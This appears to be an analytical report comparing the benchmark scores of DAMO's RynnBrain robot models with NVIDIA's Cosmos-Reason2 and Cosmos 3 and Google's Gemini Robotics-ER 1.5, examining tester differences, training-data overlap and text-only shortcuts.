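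The benchmarks that NVIDIA reported in April reflect this. The 12 benchmarks cover general vision, robotics, driving and warehouses, and only ERQA is also among DAMO's 20. NVIDIA's training raised the 8B model's average by 3.8 points on the robotics benchmarks, 21.5 on driving and 27.3 on the warehouse test. In the later tests for *Cosmos 3*, Cosmos-Reason2-8B averaged 68 on driving, compared with 44 for RynnBrain-8B, and scored 32.5 to RynnBrain's 28.4 on captioning events in video from fixed cameras. A company that wants to monitor a warehouse has good reason to choose NVIDIA's model.

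### NVIDIA's scores for the same two models

DAMO itself produced all 14 public scores for Cosmos-Reason2, so NVIDIA's figures are a useful check on them. The table covers the 11 benchmarks that both companies used. NVIDIA used the Home set of RoboSpatial, and DAMO probably did too.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B, DAMO's test | RynnBrain-8B, NVIDIA's test | Cosmos-Reason2-8B, DAMO's test | Cosmos-Reason2-8B, NVIDIA's test | Lead, DAMO | Lead, NVIDIA |
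|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-Object | 71.2 | 71.6 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | 59.9 | 59.0 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| RynnBrain-Area | 56.2 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.6 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 29.5 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 46.6 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 26.1 | 5.5 |
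| RynnBrain-Grounding | 81.6 | 74.2 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 21.6 | 1.7 |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | 90.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory | 64.5 | 61.1 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 0.5 | −3.3 |

RynnBrain's leads on Object, Spatial, Area, VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench largely persist. Its leads on RefSpatial-Bench and Grounding, which were among the five widest in DAMO's tests, shrink to 5.5 and 1.7 points. Cosmos-Reason2 narrowly leads on two of the benchmarks that were nearly tied.

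DAMO reported slightly higher scores for Cosmos-Reason2 than NVIDIA did on VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench and ERQA, so it doesn't seem to have treated the model unfairly across the board. The large differences are on tests where the model has to output a location. On Grounding, for example, NVIDIA reported a score 12.5 points higher than DAMO did.

Each model scores higher on average when its own developer runs the tests. Across the 11 benchmarks, RynnBrain averages 3.9 points more in DAMO's tests than in NVIDIA's, and Cosmos-Reason2 averages 3.3 points more in NVIDIA's than in DAMO's. A developer knows which prompts and answer formats suit its own model, so these gaps needn't involve bad faith.

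Five of the general vision tests also appear in both reports. RynnBrain leads on four of them in each report, but the exception differs. In DAMO's report, RynnBrain is 2.0 points behind on RealWorldQA and 2.5 ahead on MVBench. In NVIDIA's, it is 4.3 points ahead on RealWorldQA and 0.6 behind on MVBench.

### Why the scores differ

The training data that NVIDIA added in March may have changed Cosmos-Reason2 between the two tests. But that data is mainly about driving, fixed cameras, physics and surgery, so it seems unlikely to improve a model's ability to find household objects. NVIDIA's scores for the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also differ from DAMO's. They are 6.0 points higher on Grounding and 5.8 points lower on RefSpatial-Bench. The way each company ran the tests must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

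The two companies' results differ most for the smallest models. On Grounding, *RynnBrain 1.1* lists 79.1 for RynnBrain-2B and 14.5 for Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a lead of 64.6 points for DAMO's model. NVIDIA lists 45.5 and 54.3, a lead of 8.8 points for its own model. A model's ability to find objects can't differ that much between two tests on the same benchmark, so one or both companies probably had trouble with the format of the other model's answers.

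Cosmos-Reason2's scores also depend on how much it reasons before answering. NVIDIA recommends a generous output limit and an instruction that tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. If a tester omits this instruction, the model may answer without reasoning. Dang and colleagues don't say in their evaluation chapter whether they followed NVIDIA's advice. NVIDIA used the open-source toolkit VLMEvalKit but doesn't list each model's reasoning setting in its account of the tests.

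Results from a third laboratory show that such differences are common. *Metric-Bench* (2026), a paper on judging distances indoors, reports a RoboSpatial score of 53.1 for the base model, compared with 58.2 in DAMO's table and 64.8 in NVIDIA's. This 11.7-point range for one model is larger than RynnBrain's 6.9-point lead over Cosmos-Reason2 in NVIDIA's test. The base model's three ERQA scores are much closer, from 42.3 to 44.8, perhaps because multiple-choice answers leave less room for formatting errors.

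*PhysBrain 1.5* dealt with this problem by retesting every rival with one scoring rule per benchmark and each model's recommended reasoning settings and format for points. Retesting RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B the same way would settle most of the disagreement between the two companies.

### Benchmarks outside DAMO's tables

NVIDIA also used six benchmarks that DAMO didn't, and RynnBrain leads on only one of them.

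| Benchmark | Subject | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SparBench | Spatial reasoning | 49.5 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | Spatial reasoning from video | 28.2 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| Cosmos-CS | Physical common sense | 54.1 | 63.1 | 58.4 |
| Cosmos-ER | Embodied reasoning | 54.9 | 71.2 | 56.9 |
| HealthSurgiBench | Operating rooms | 23.3 | 46.9 | 23.0 |
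| Where2Place | Pointing to free space | 11.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |

RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2-8B on ten of the 17 robotics benchmarks and averages 52.4 against 51.3 across all of them. Each model tends to do better on benchmarks from its own developer. RynnBrain leads on five of the six that DAMO built, and NVIDIA built three of the seven on which RynnBrain trails (Cosmos-CS, Cosmos-ER and HealthSurgiBench).

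RynnBrain-8B's Where2Place score of 11.0 almost certainly understates its ability. The model did well on RefSpatial-Bench and Area, which also test finding free space, and its base model scored 53.0 on Where2Place. RynnBrain-2B also scored exactly 11.0. Most likely, NVIDIA's program misread RynnBrain's coordinates, much as DAMO's program seems to have misread some rivals' boxes.

NVIDIA's test includes seven benchmarks other than Where2Place and those built by either model's developer. RynnBrain leads on five of them, and its average lead across all seven is 5.9 points. That average is probably the best single estimate of its advantage over Cosmos-Reason2, because other groups wrote the questions and NVIDIA, which develops Cosmos-Reason2, ran the tests. However, it mainly reflects spatial reasoning, which most of the seven benchmarks test.

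It is also weak evidence about precise pointing. In *EPIC-Bench* (2026), an outside test of finding objects and regions in robots' surroundings, RynnBrain-8B scored 22.3 overall and Cosmos-Reason1-7B, the predecessor of Cosmos-Reason2, scored 23.3. That doesn't rank RynnBrain against Cosmos-Reason2, but it is a reason not to expect RynnBrain to have a wide lead on every test of this kind.

### NVIDIA's newer models

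The 32B version of Cosmos-Reason2 averages 55.0 on NVIDIA's 17 robotics benchmarks, 2.6 points above RynnBrain-8B, but has four times as many parameters. NVIDIA did not include RynnBrain-30B-A3B, which would have been a more natural comparison.

On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Cosmos 3, a family of models that combines visual reasoning with generating images, video, sound and robot actions. The mid-sized model, Cosmos 3 Nano, is the successor to Cosmos-Reason2 to compare with RynnBrain-8B. NVIDIA's average score is 55.1 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 52.4 for RynnBrain, although RynnBrain leads on nine of the 17 benchmarks. Without the doubtful Where2Place score, RynnBrain would be slightly ahead, at 55.0 against 54.5, so the two are roughly level.

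DAMO's tables also overstate how much Cosmos 3 Nano improves on Cosmos-Reason2-8B in Grounding. They give the older model 60.0, which DAMO measured itself, and the newer one 72.9, which matches NVIDIA's figure. When NVIDIA tested both, the older model scored 72.5, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change of tester. On RefSpatial-Bench, the newer model does improve on the older one, scoring 53.1 against 41.1.

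*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), a report on another robot model, gives scores for RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos 3 Nano on 18 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and grounding. Cosmos 3 Nano leads on nine, RynnBrain leads on seven, and they tie on two. Many of the scores are identical to those the two companies published, so the comparison is only partly independent.

DAMO's newer models regain the lead, by its own account. In *RynnBrain 1.1*, the 9B model scores higher than Cosmos 3 Nano on all 13 benchmarks with scores for both, counting RoboSpatial once. Ten of the 13 Cosmos scores match NVIDIA's published figures, so the comparison again uses results obtained under two laboratories' settings. Different settings could explain the leads of 1.5 points on ERQA and 2.1 on Trajectory, but are unlikely to explain those of 20.0 on VSI-Bench and 36.1 on Object.

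RynnUnify, DAMO's model from October, also has RynnBrain's advantage in spatial reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report that it averages 57.9 over ten measures of embodied understanding, against 53.2 for Cosmos 3 Nano, with leads of 12.2 points on VSI-Bench and 10.7 on RoboSpatial.

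## How RynnBrain compares with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

Google and DAMO have published scores for their robot models on five of the same benchmarks. RynnBrain-8B scores higher than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on VSI-Bench, RoboSpatial, RefSpatial-Bench and, narrowly, MindCube, but lower on ERQA. These results give some support to DAMO's claim to have surpassed Google's model on 16 benchmarks, but they cover only five, and each company tested its own model in its own way.

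The two main tables by Dang and colleagues compare RynnBrain with 11 other models, but not with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The text of their launch-day project page doesn't mention it either, though the page presents its results as pictures. DAMO's July report, *RynnBrain 1.1*, published almost six months after the launch, includes a column for the model.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro is a poor substitute

The only Google model in the February tables is the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. It beats RynnBrain-30B-A3B on eight of the 20 embodied benchmarks: MMSI-Bench, ERQA, EgoTextVQA, MindCube, RefSpatial-Bench, ShareRobot-Trajectory, and the Area and Trajectory parts of RynnBrain-Bench. The scores that DAMO listed in July show why these results can't be used as a rough guide to how Google's robot model would have done.

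| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 74.5 | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| RoboSpatial | 70.0 | 56.0 | 62.6 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 65.5 | 48.5 |
| MindCube | 63.4 | 70.8 | 54.7 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 70.5 | 54.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro beats RynnBrain on MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 loses to RynnBrain on both. On RoboSpatial, the older Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 does better than Gemini 3 Pro. Using Gemini 3 Pro's scores in place of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's would therefore overstate the robot model's performance on MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench and understate it on RoboSpatial.

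### How Google tested its model

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores on 15 benchmarks. Four test pointing, and the other 11 test question answering about images or video. Google averaged the scores in each group, then averaged the two results. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 52.6 on pointing and 66.5 on question answering, for an overall score of 59.6. GPT-5 scored 51.1 overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.7.

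This method gives each pointing benchmark almost three times the weight of a question benchmark, which favors a model that is unusually good at pointing. In a plain average of all 15 benchmarks, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 leads GPT-5 by 2.2 points instead of 8.5. GPT-5 scores higher on the question benchmarks, averaging 71.4.

Google's record was also for the total across the 15 benchmarks, not for each one. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 has the highest score on only three: the two parts of RoboSpatial, which Google counts separately, and Where2Place. A rival could therefore beat it on many of the benchmarks without contradicting Google's claim.

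Google used another of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade answers to questions, including multiple-choice ones. Google's reported scores on these questions are therefore less likely to suffer from the formatting failures that seem to have lowered some rivals' scores in DAMO's tests.

### The five shared benchmarks

In the table below, DAMO measured RynnBrain-8B and Google measured its own model. The difference is between RynnBrain-8B and Google's model with thinking on.

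| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B | ER 1.5, thinking on | Difference | ER 1.5, thinking off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 45.8 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 60.1 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 25.3 |
| RoboSpatial, questions | 80.0 | 79.3 | 0.7 | 57.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 48.5 | 10.7 | 41.8 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 54.7 | 1.9 | 47.7 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 54.8 | −8.0 | 47.0 |

DAMO's July table repeats the scores Google reported with thinking turned on and adds a combined RoboSpatial score of 62.6, which isn't in Google's table. DAMO probably calculated it from Google's two RoboSpatial scores, because their weighted average is 62.6 if pointing counts for about 35 per cent, as it does in RynnBrain's own total. RynnBrain-8B's total of 73.1 is 10.5 points higher.

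RynnBrain's 25-point lead on VSI-Bench is its most convincing. Google doesn't explain how it scored estimates of distance and size, but strict scoring of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is unlikely to account for the gap. Google reports 51.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark, while *ACE-Brain-0.5* lists 43.4 for the same model, so Google's scoring looks generous, if anything.

On RoboSpatial, the two models score about the same on yes-or-no questions, but RynnBrain scores much higher on pointing, much as it did against Cosmos-Reason2. Google ran this test itself, so its model's different coordinate order is unlikely to have lowered its score.

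On the 200 pictures of RefSpatial-Bench, two equally good models would differ by 10.7 points or more only about one time in 30, assuming their mistakes are independent. A bigger reason for doubt is that NVIDIA gives RynnBrain a score of 46.6, which would put Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 slightly ahead.

RynnBrain leads by 1.9 points on MindCube, but the result is best treated as a tie because scores for a single model can differ by much more than that. Google reports 58.0 for GPT-5, while the results of Wang and colleagues work out to about 38 or 47, depending on the version of the benchmark.

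Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's lead on ERQA is 32 of the 400 questions. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about one time in 40. The larger RynnBrain-30B-A3B trails Google's model by 8.5 points. Google's robotics team wrote the benchmark, which could have helped its model, but GPT-5 scored higher, at 59.0.

### How much thinking matters

With thinking turned off, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scores 47.0 on ERQA, which is one more correct answer than RynnBrain-8B. Almost all of its lead therefore comes from reasoning before it answers. An earlier Google paper, *Gemini Robotics*, reported the same effect. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, when told to reason step by step, scored higher than the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental did when answering directly.

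RynnBrain-8B starts from the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL, not the "Thinking" version, so it probably answered most of these questions without much reasoning. DAMO also trained RynnBrain-CoP-8B to reason in writing, but compared it with other thinking models only on affordances, areas and paths. An ERQA score for RynnBrain-CoP-8B would show whether reasoning closes the gap with Google's model.

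Thinking had an even larger effect on RoboSpatial's yes-or-no questions, raising the score of Google's model from 57.7, not far above guessing, to 79.3. But it lowered the model's score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, from 65.2 to 57.8, and on the pointing test Point-Bench from 73.3 to 71.6.

Whether Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 should be tested with thinking on or off depends on the claim. For comparing the quality of answers, thinking should be on. But DAMO's broadest claim in the technical report covers only models that take about as long to answer as RynnBrain, and thinking adds time. With thinking off, RynnBrain-8B leads on every row of the table except ERQA, where the two are practically level. Even then, it is hard to tell whether their answering times match, because Google's model runs on Google's servers and RynnBrain runs on whatever computer the user has.

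### Results from other laboratories

Yuan, Huang and colleagues reported in *Embodied-R1.5* that their own eight-billion-parameter model surpassed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They built an evaluation toolkit that handles different models' coordinate formats, which removes one common source of unfair scores. Their comparison doesn't include RynnBrain, but it provides a second set of scores for Google's model.

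| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B, DAMO's test | RynnBrain-8B, NVIDIA's test | ER 1.5, Google's figures | ER 1.5, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 71.4 | 62.6 | 40.1 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 46.6 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 43.0 | 54.8 | 48.5 |

In every combination of scores, RynnBrain leads on VSI-Bench by at least 17.2 points and on RoboSpatial by at least 8.8, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 leads on ERQA by 1.7 to 11.8. On RefSpatial-Bench, the leader depends on which scores are compared, and the results range from a 1.9-point lead for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to a 19.5-point lead for RynnBrain. Yuan and colleagues used a larger set of RefSpatial-Bench questions, so their score isn't strictly comparable.

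RynnBrain and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 each lead on two of the four benchmarks under the combination of scores least favourable to RynnBrain, which uses NVIDIA's scores for RynnBrain and Google's for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. NVIDIA makes neither model, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

The scores from Yuan and colleagues are not a fully independent check. Their figures for VSI-Bench, EmbSpatial, CV-Bench and OpenEQA match Google's thinking-off scores to the decimal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence across four benchmarks. Either some of the figures came from Google's table or the two tests were very similar. Either way, the figures reflect Google's model with thinking off or nearly off, so they shouldn't count as evidence that Google exaggerated its thinking-on scores.

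Yuan and colleagues' claim that RynnBrain surpasses Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also rests on averages. They describe a clear advantage across all the areas they tested, but RynnBrain scored 46.0 on ERQA and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 48.5. RynnBrain can therefore be better on average and still do worse on the test that matters most to a particular user.

*ACE-Brain-0.5* and *ABot-ER* (2026) both include RynnBrain-8B in their comparisons but not Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Running RynnBrain and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 through the same scoring program would remove most of the uncertainty about how they compare.

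### How much of the lead came from DAMO's training

Even before DAMO trained it, RynnBrain's base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored higher than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on two of the shared benchmarks. The Qwen3-VL-8B scores come from DAMO's February table.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | ER 1.5, thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 60.3 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 53.4 | 59.2 | 48.5 |
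| RoboSpatial | 58.2 | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| MindCube | 36.0 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| ERQA | 44.8 | 46.8 | 54.8 |

The base model accounts for 14.5 points of RynnBrain's 25.2-point lead on VSI-Bench. On RoboSpatial and MindCube, the base model scored below Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and DAMO's training raised it above. On ERQA, the base model trailed by 10 points, and DAMO's training narrowed the gap by only two.

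The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also did well in tests by Yuan and colleagues. It averaged 67.0 on questions about scenes and space, against 60.6 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It also led by 59.2 to 52.4 on pointing and by 54.2 to 41.3 on questions about planning and correcting mistakes. Google's model probably ran with thinking turned off in at least some of these tests, so its averages may be too low. Even so, beating it was less impressive by February 2026 than the launch claim suggests, since a general-purpose model that anyone could download was already doing so on several tests.

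### Scores on other benchmarks

RynnBrain-8B has since been tested on some of Google's 15 benchmarks that DAMO left out of its February tables. RynnBrain and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also both have scores on another benchmark, RoboAfford, but from different outside laboratories.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B | Who tested it | ER 1.5 | Who tested it | Difference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| EmbSpatial | 80.4 | DAMO | 78.4 | Google | 2.0 |
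| SAT | 78.0 | *ACE-Brain-0.5* | 76.7 | Google | 1.3 |
| Point-Bench | 65.8 | *ACE-Brain-0.5* | 71.6 | Google | −5.8 |
| RoboAfford | 50.3 | *ACE-Brain-0.5* | 57.6 | Yuan and colleagues | −7.3 |
| Where2Place | 11.0 | NVIDIA | 59.0 | Google | −48.0 |

The EmbSpatial and SAT scores are too close to show which model is better. EmbSpatial tests understanding of spatial relations from a robot's viewpoint, and SAT also tests spatial reasoning. *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports a SAT score for Gemini 2.5 Pro that is four points higher than Google's, so RynnBrain's 1.3-point lead on SAT could easily come from different test settings.

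Google's win is more reliable on Point-Bench, PointArena's test set. *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports a score of 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google reports 62.7, which suggests that their settings are similar. Yuan and colleagues also got 70.7 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, nearly the same as Google's result.

RynnBrain seems to be the better choice for finding an empty spot for a mug, but not necessarily for other kinds of pointing. RoboSpatial's pointing part covers free space around objects. Point-Bench is broader and includes counting objects by pointing at each one and following corrections such as "move the point slightly up". Google's model scored 86.8 on the counting part and 67.8 on the corrections.

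The last two rows are poor evidence. NVIDIA's program probably misread RynnBrain-8B's answers on Where2Place, and RoboAfford may have the same problem. DAMO trained RynnBrain on RoboAfford data, yet its score of 50.3 is almost 20 points below the 69.9 that Yuan and colleagues report for its base model. Training on similar examples shouldn't make a model that much worse.

The closest comparison on planning questions uses RynnBrain 1.1-9B, the July model, which scored 60.3 on RoboVQA and 44.3 on EgoPlan-Bench2 in tests by Lu and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues report 32.6 and 32.0 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Both teams also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 9.6 points higher on EgoPlan-Bench2 in Lu and colleagues' tests than in Yuan and colleagues'. Most of RynnBrain's 12.3-point lead on that benchmark could therefore come from differences in test settings.

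The 27.7-point gap on RoboVQA is too large for that explanation, since the two teams' scores for Qwen3-VL-8B differ by only 3.6 points. However, DAMO trained RynnBrain on RoboVQA data. GPT-5.4 also scored only 31.8 in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, which is surprisingly low for such a capable model. Part of a model's score may depend on wording its answers like those in the dataset.

### Where there is nothing to compare

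Neither Google's report nor DAMO's July table gives Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 a score on the other 15 of DAMO's 20 embodied benchmarks. Six of these are the parts of RynnBrain-Bench. The other nine are MMSI-Bench, the four tests on first-person video and robot recordings, the two ShareRobot tests and the two grasp tests. RynnBrain may well be better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at some of them, but we can't tell from these reports.

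Google also tested the ability to judge whether a robot has completed a step, a skill missing from DAMO's tables. In the coffee example, the robot needs to detect whether the lid is shut before it starts the machine.

In one version of this test, Google replayed recordings of robots at work and asked the model for a verdict five times a second. Google simulated the model's response time and counted the latest verdict available at each moment. If a model takes two seconds to respond, its verdict describes a scene ten frames old, and a mug may have slipped from the gripper since. Google found that slow models did badly for this reason, however good their answers were. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did well both in this version and in one without a time limit.

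*ACE-Brain-0.5* includes a checklist of robot models' abilities, which lists neither RynnBrain nor Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as able to monitor a task as it happens. That seems wrong for Gemini, since Google had published tests of this skill for the previous version. RynnBrain might also have the skill, since it accepts video and answers questions about actions, but DAMO would need to test it on successful and failed attempts to find out.

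### The newer models

DAMO's July models extend the lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on most of the shared benchmarks, but not on ERQA.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | ER 1.5, thinking on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 74.9 | 75.0 | 45.8 |
| MindCube | 86.9 | 89.6 | 54.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 67.2 | 79.1 | 48.5 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 69.7 | 69.7 | 31.1 |
| RoboSpatial, questions | 68.0 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
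| ERQA | 47.5 | 54.3 | 54.8 |

The MindCube scores are no longer close, and possible differences between versions of the benchmark can't easily explain a gap of more than 30 points. On ERQA, DAMO needed a 122-billion-parameter model to come within two questions of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's score. Google's model is also ahead of both on RoboSpatial's yes-or-no questions.

*RynnBrain 1.1* adds a test of locating objects in three dimensions. The model has to draw a box around an object in a single photograph and give its position, size and orientation in real units, which tells a robot how far and in which direction to reach. On the SUN RGB-D collection of indoor scenes, the 9B model scored 41.1. The original Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's first robot reasoning model and the predecessor of version 1.5, scored 48.3. RynnBrain still trails, but DAMO's claim that it substantially narrows the gap is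 reasonable for a model of this size.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model in DAMO's table, was two versions old by the time DAMO published its results. DAMO could hardly have included Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on 30 July, the day before the date on DAMO's report, but ER 1.6 had been out for more than three months.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are only weak evidence of how newer versions of Gemini Robotics-ER would perform. Google built ER 1.6 on Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scores 15.7 points higher than ER 1.5 on ERQA but only 3.0 points higher on VSI-Bench. If the robot models improved in a similar way, Google's lead in reasoning about actions would have grown, while RynnBrain would still be well ahead at judging sizes and distances.

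## How far the scores can be trusted

RynnBrain-8B beats its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by an average of 8.1 points on the 13 public embodied benchmarks scored from 0 to 100. Part of that gain could come from DAMO training RynnBrain on datasets closely related to several of the benchmarks. Chance and test settings also affect the scores, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a robot will work.

### Practice questions and leaked answers

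Researchers usually divide a dataset into a training split, which anyone may use to train a model, and a test split, which they reserve for evaluating it. Leakage means the test questions and answers have got into the training data.

EgoTaskQA includes a question about cutting an apple without first washing "something". A model trained on the benchmark's training split may have learned that such questions depend on what the person washed, but it still has to find the washing in a new video. If the test question had leaked into its training data, the model could remember that the answer was "yes".

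Even legitimate practice gives a model an advantage over rivals that haven't had it, because the model learns how the questions are worded, what form the answers should take and which answers are common. A robot's owner is unlikely to word requests like EgoTaskQA questions, so some of that advantage would disappear in use.

When Dang and colleagues describe the training data, they name the datasets but not the splits, and they don't mention checking it for test questions. If DAMO used all of Robo2VLM-1, for instance, the training data might have included some test questions. There is no direct evidence of leakage, and the QAEgo4D result is evidence against it on that benchmark, since leaked answers would have raised the score.

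The table shows how much RynnBrain-8B gained over its base model on each benchmark, with the related training data.

| Benchmark | Related training data | Gain |
|---|---|---:|
| EgoTaskQA | EgoTaskQA | +14.7 |
| Open-X VQA | Robo2VLM | +14.2 |
| VSI-Bench | VSI-590K | +10.7 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | ShareRobot | +7.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | RefSpatial | +5.8 |
| QAEgo4D | QAEgo4D | −0.1 |
| MindCube | None by name | +20.6 |
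| RoboSpatial | None by name | +14.9 |
| MMSI-Bench | None by name | +10.0 |
| VMRD-Grasp | None by name | +7.0 |
| Cornell-Grasp | None by name | +5.4 |
| ERQA | None by name | +2.0 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | None by name | −7.3 |

The ShareRobot training data matches the benchmarks less closely than it appears to. DAMO lists it under understanding tasks, not under affordances or movement paths, so RynnBrain may have been trained on ShareRobot's pictures but not on the kind of answer the benchmarks require. This could be one reason RynnBrain-8B hardly improved on ShareRobot-Trajectory.

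### Does the overlap explain the gains?

RynnBrain-8B gained an average of 8.8 points on the six benchmarks with related training data and 7.5 on the other seven. If overlap with the training data were the main cause of the gains, the difference should be larger. But matching names is a crude way to detect overlap, and it probably misclassifies MindCube, where RynnBrain gained most.

DAMO's training data includes SenseNova-SI-800K, a public set of spatial questions from the Chinese company SenseTime. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) describes the full collection of about eight million examples, which includes MindCube's training questions. The 800K set is a tenth of that size. If it has the same mix, RynnBrain was trained on MindCube questions too.

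Counting MindCube as an overlap changes the averages to 10.5 points for benchmarks with overlap and 5.3 for those without. EgoTextVQA could also count as an overlap, since some of RynnBrain's text-reading examples come from the same video collection, and moving it too brings the averages back to 8.3 and 7.9. Any conclusion from these averages is weak because it depends so much on how one sorts the 13 benchmarks.

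Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose model about the size of RynnBrain-8B, on different datasets and tested the resulting models.

| Training added to InternVL3-8B | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube-Tiny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 |
| VSI-590K | 64.0 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| SenseNova-SI-800K | 60.9 | 36.4 | 56.9 |
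| SenseNova-SI-800K, text only | 50.2 | 28.2 | 44.2 |

Training on VSI-590K raised the VSI-Bench score by 21.9 points, but it added only one point on MMSI-Bench and lowered the MindCube score by 14.8 points. A model can therefore improve a lot on VSI-Bench without getting better at spatial reasoning in general. RynnBrain was also trained on VSI-590K, so its VSI-Bench score alone is weak evidence of a general improvement.

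RynnBrain's gain on MMSI-Bench's human-written questions is better evidence, because VSI-590K barely helps with them. However, SenseNova-SI-800K raised InternVL3-8B's score there by 8.4 points, close to RynnBrain's gain of 10.0. Much of RynnBrain's gain could therefore come from this public dataset rather than from DAMO's own data. The two experiments started from different models, so the comparison is rough. DAMO could settle this by training RynnBrain without the SenseNova data.

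RoboSpatial is a more encouraging case. DAMO doesn't list RoboSpatial's training set among RynnBrain's training data, but it did train the model on 3.37 million examples of locating areas such as free space on a surface. If those examples helped RynnBrain find room for a mug in RoboSpatial's photographs, the model learned a skill that carries over to new pictures.

The listed training sources don't fully explain the rise in MindCube scores. *RynnBrain 1.1* lists the same four sources of spatial questions as the February report, but its 9B model scores 86.9 on MindCube, 30 points more than RynnBrain-8B. The 9B model's new 3D training data doesn't fully explain the gain, because the 122B model scored 89.6 without it. DAMO may have used more questions from the same sources, but the July list doesn't give amounts.

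### Answering without looking

The last row of the table above comes from a test in which Cai and colleagues removed the images from the SenseNova training data. InternVL3-8B still gained 8.1 points on VSI-Bench, 43 per cent of its gain with images, presumably by learning typical sizes and counts. On MMSI-Bench, training on text alone added only 0.2 points.

Another research group made VSI-Debiased, a version of VSI-Bench without the questions that models can answer from text alone. Cai and colleagues tested models on both versions with 32 video frames. Their own SenseNova-SI model scored 68.7 on the original and 62.8 on VSI-Debiased, while Cambrian-S-7B, whose developers created VSI-590K, fell from 63.6 to 55.6. Both models still do fairly well, so they clearly use the video, but the original scores overstate how much. Dang and colleagues don't report a VSI-Debiased score for RynnBrain.

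MindCube has a more serious problem. Cai and colleagues also ran it without any images:

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model trained only on MindCube questions | 51.7 | 50.7 |
| SenseNova-SI (InternVL3-8B) | 85.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9 | 39.7 |

The model in the first row learned almost nothing about using images, and it would have scored about the same with unrelated images or none at all. Guessing gives about 33, so training on the questions adds some 18 points even for a model that can't see.

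RynnBrain-8B's 56.6 is only a few points above these blind scores. The blind scores are from MindCube-Tiny, and DAMO probably used that version too, because its July table lists a small SenseNova model with exactly the score Cai and colleagues report for it on Tiny. If RynnBrain learned the same shortcut, most of its 24-point margin over guessing could have little to do with imagining a scene. RynnBrain 1.1-9B scores far enough above 50 that it must be using the pictures.

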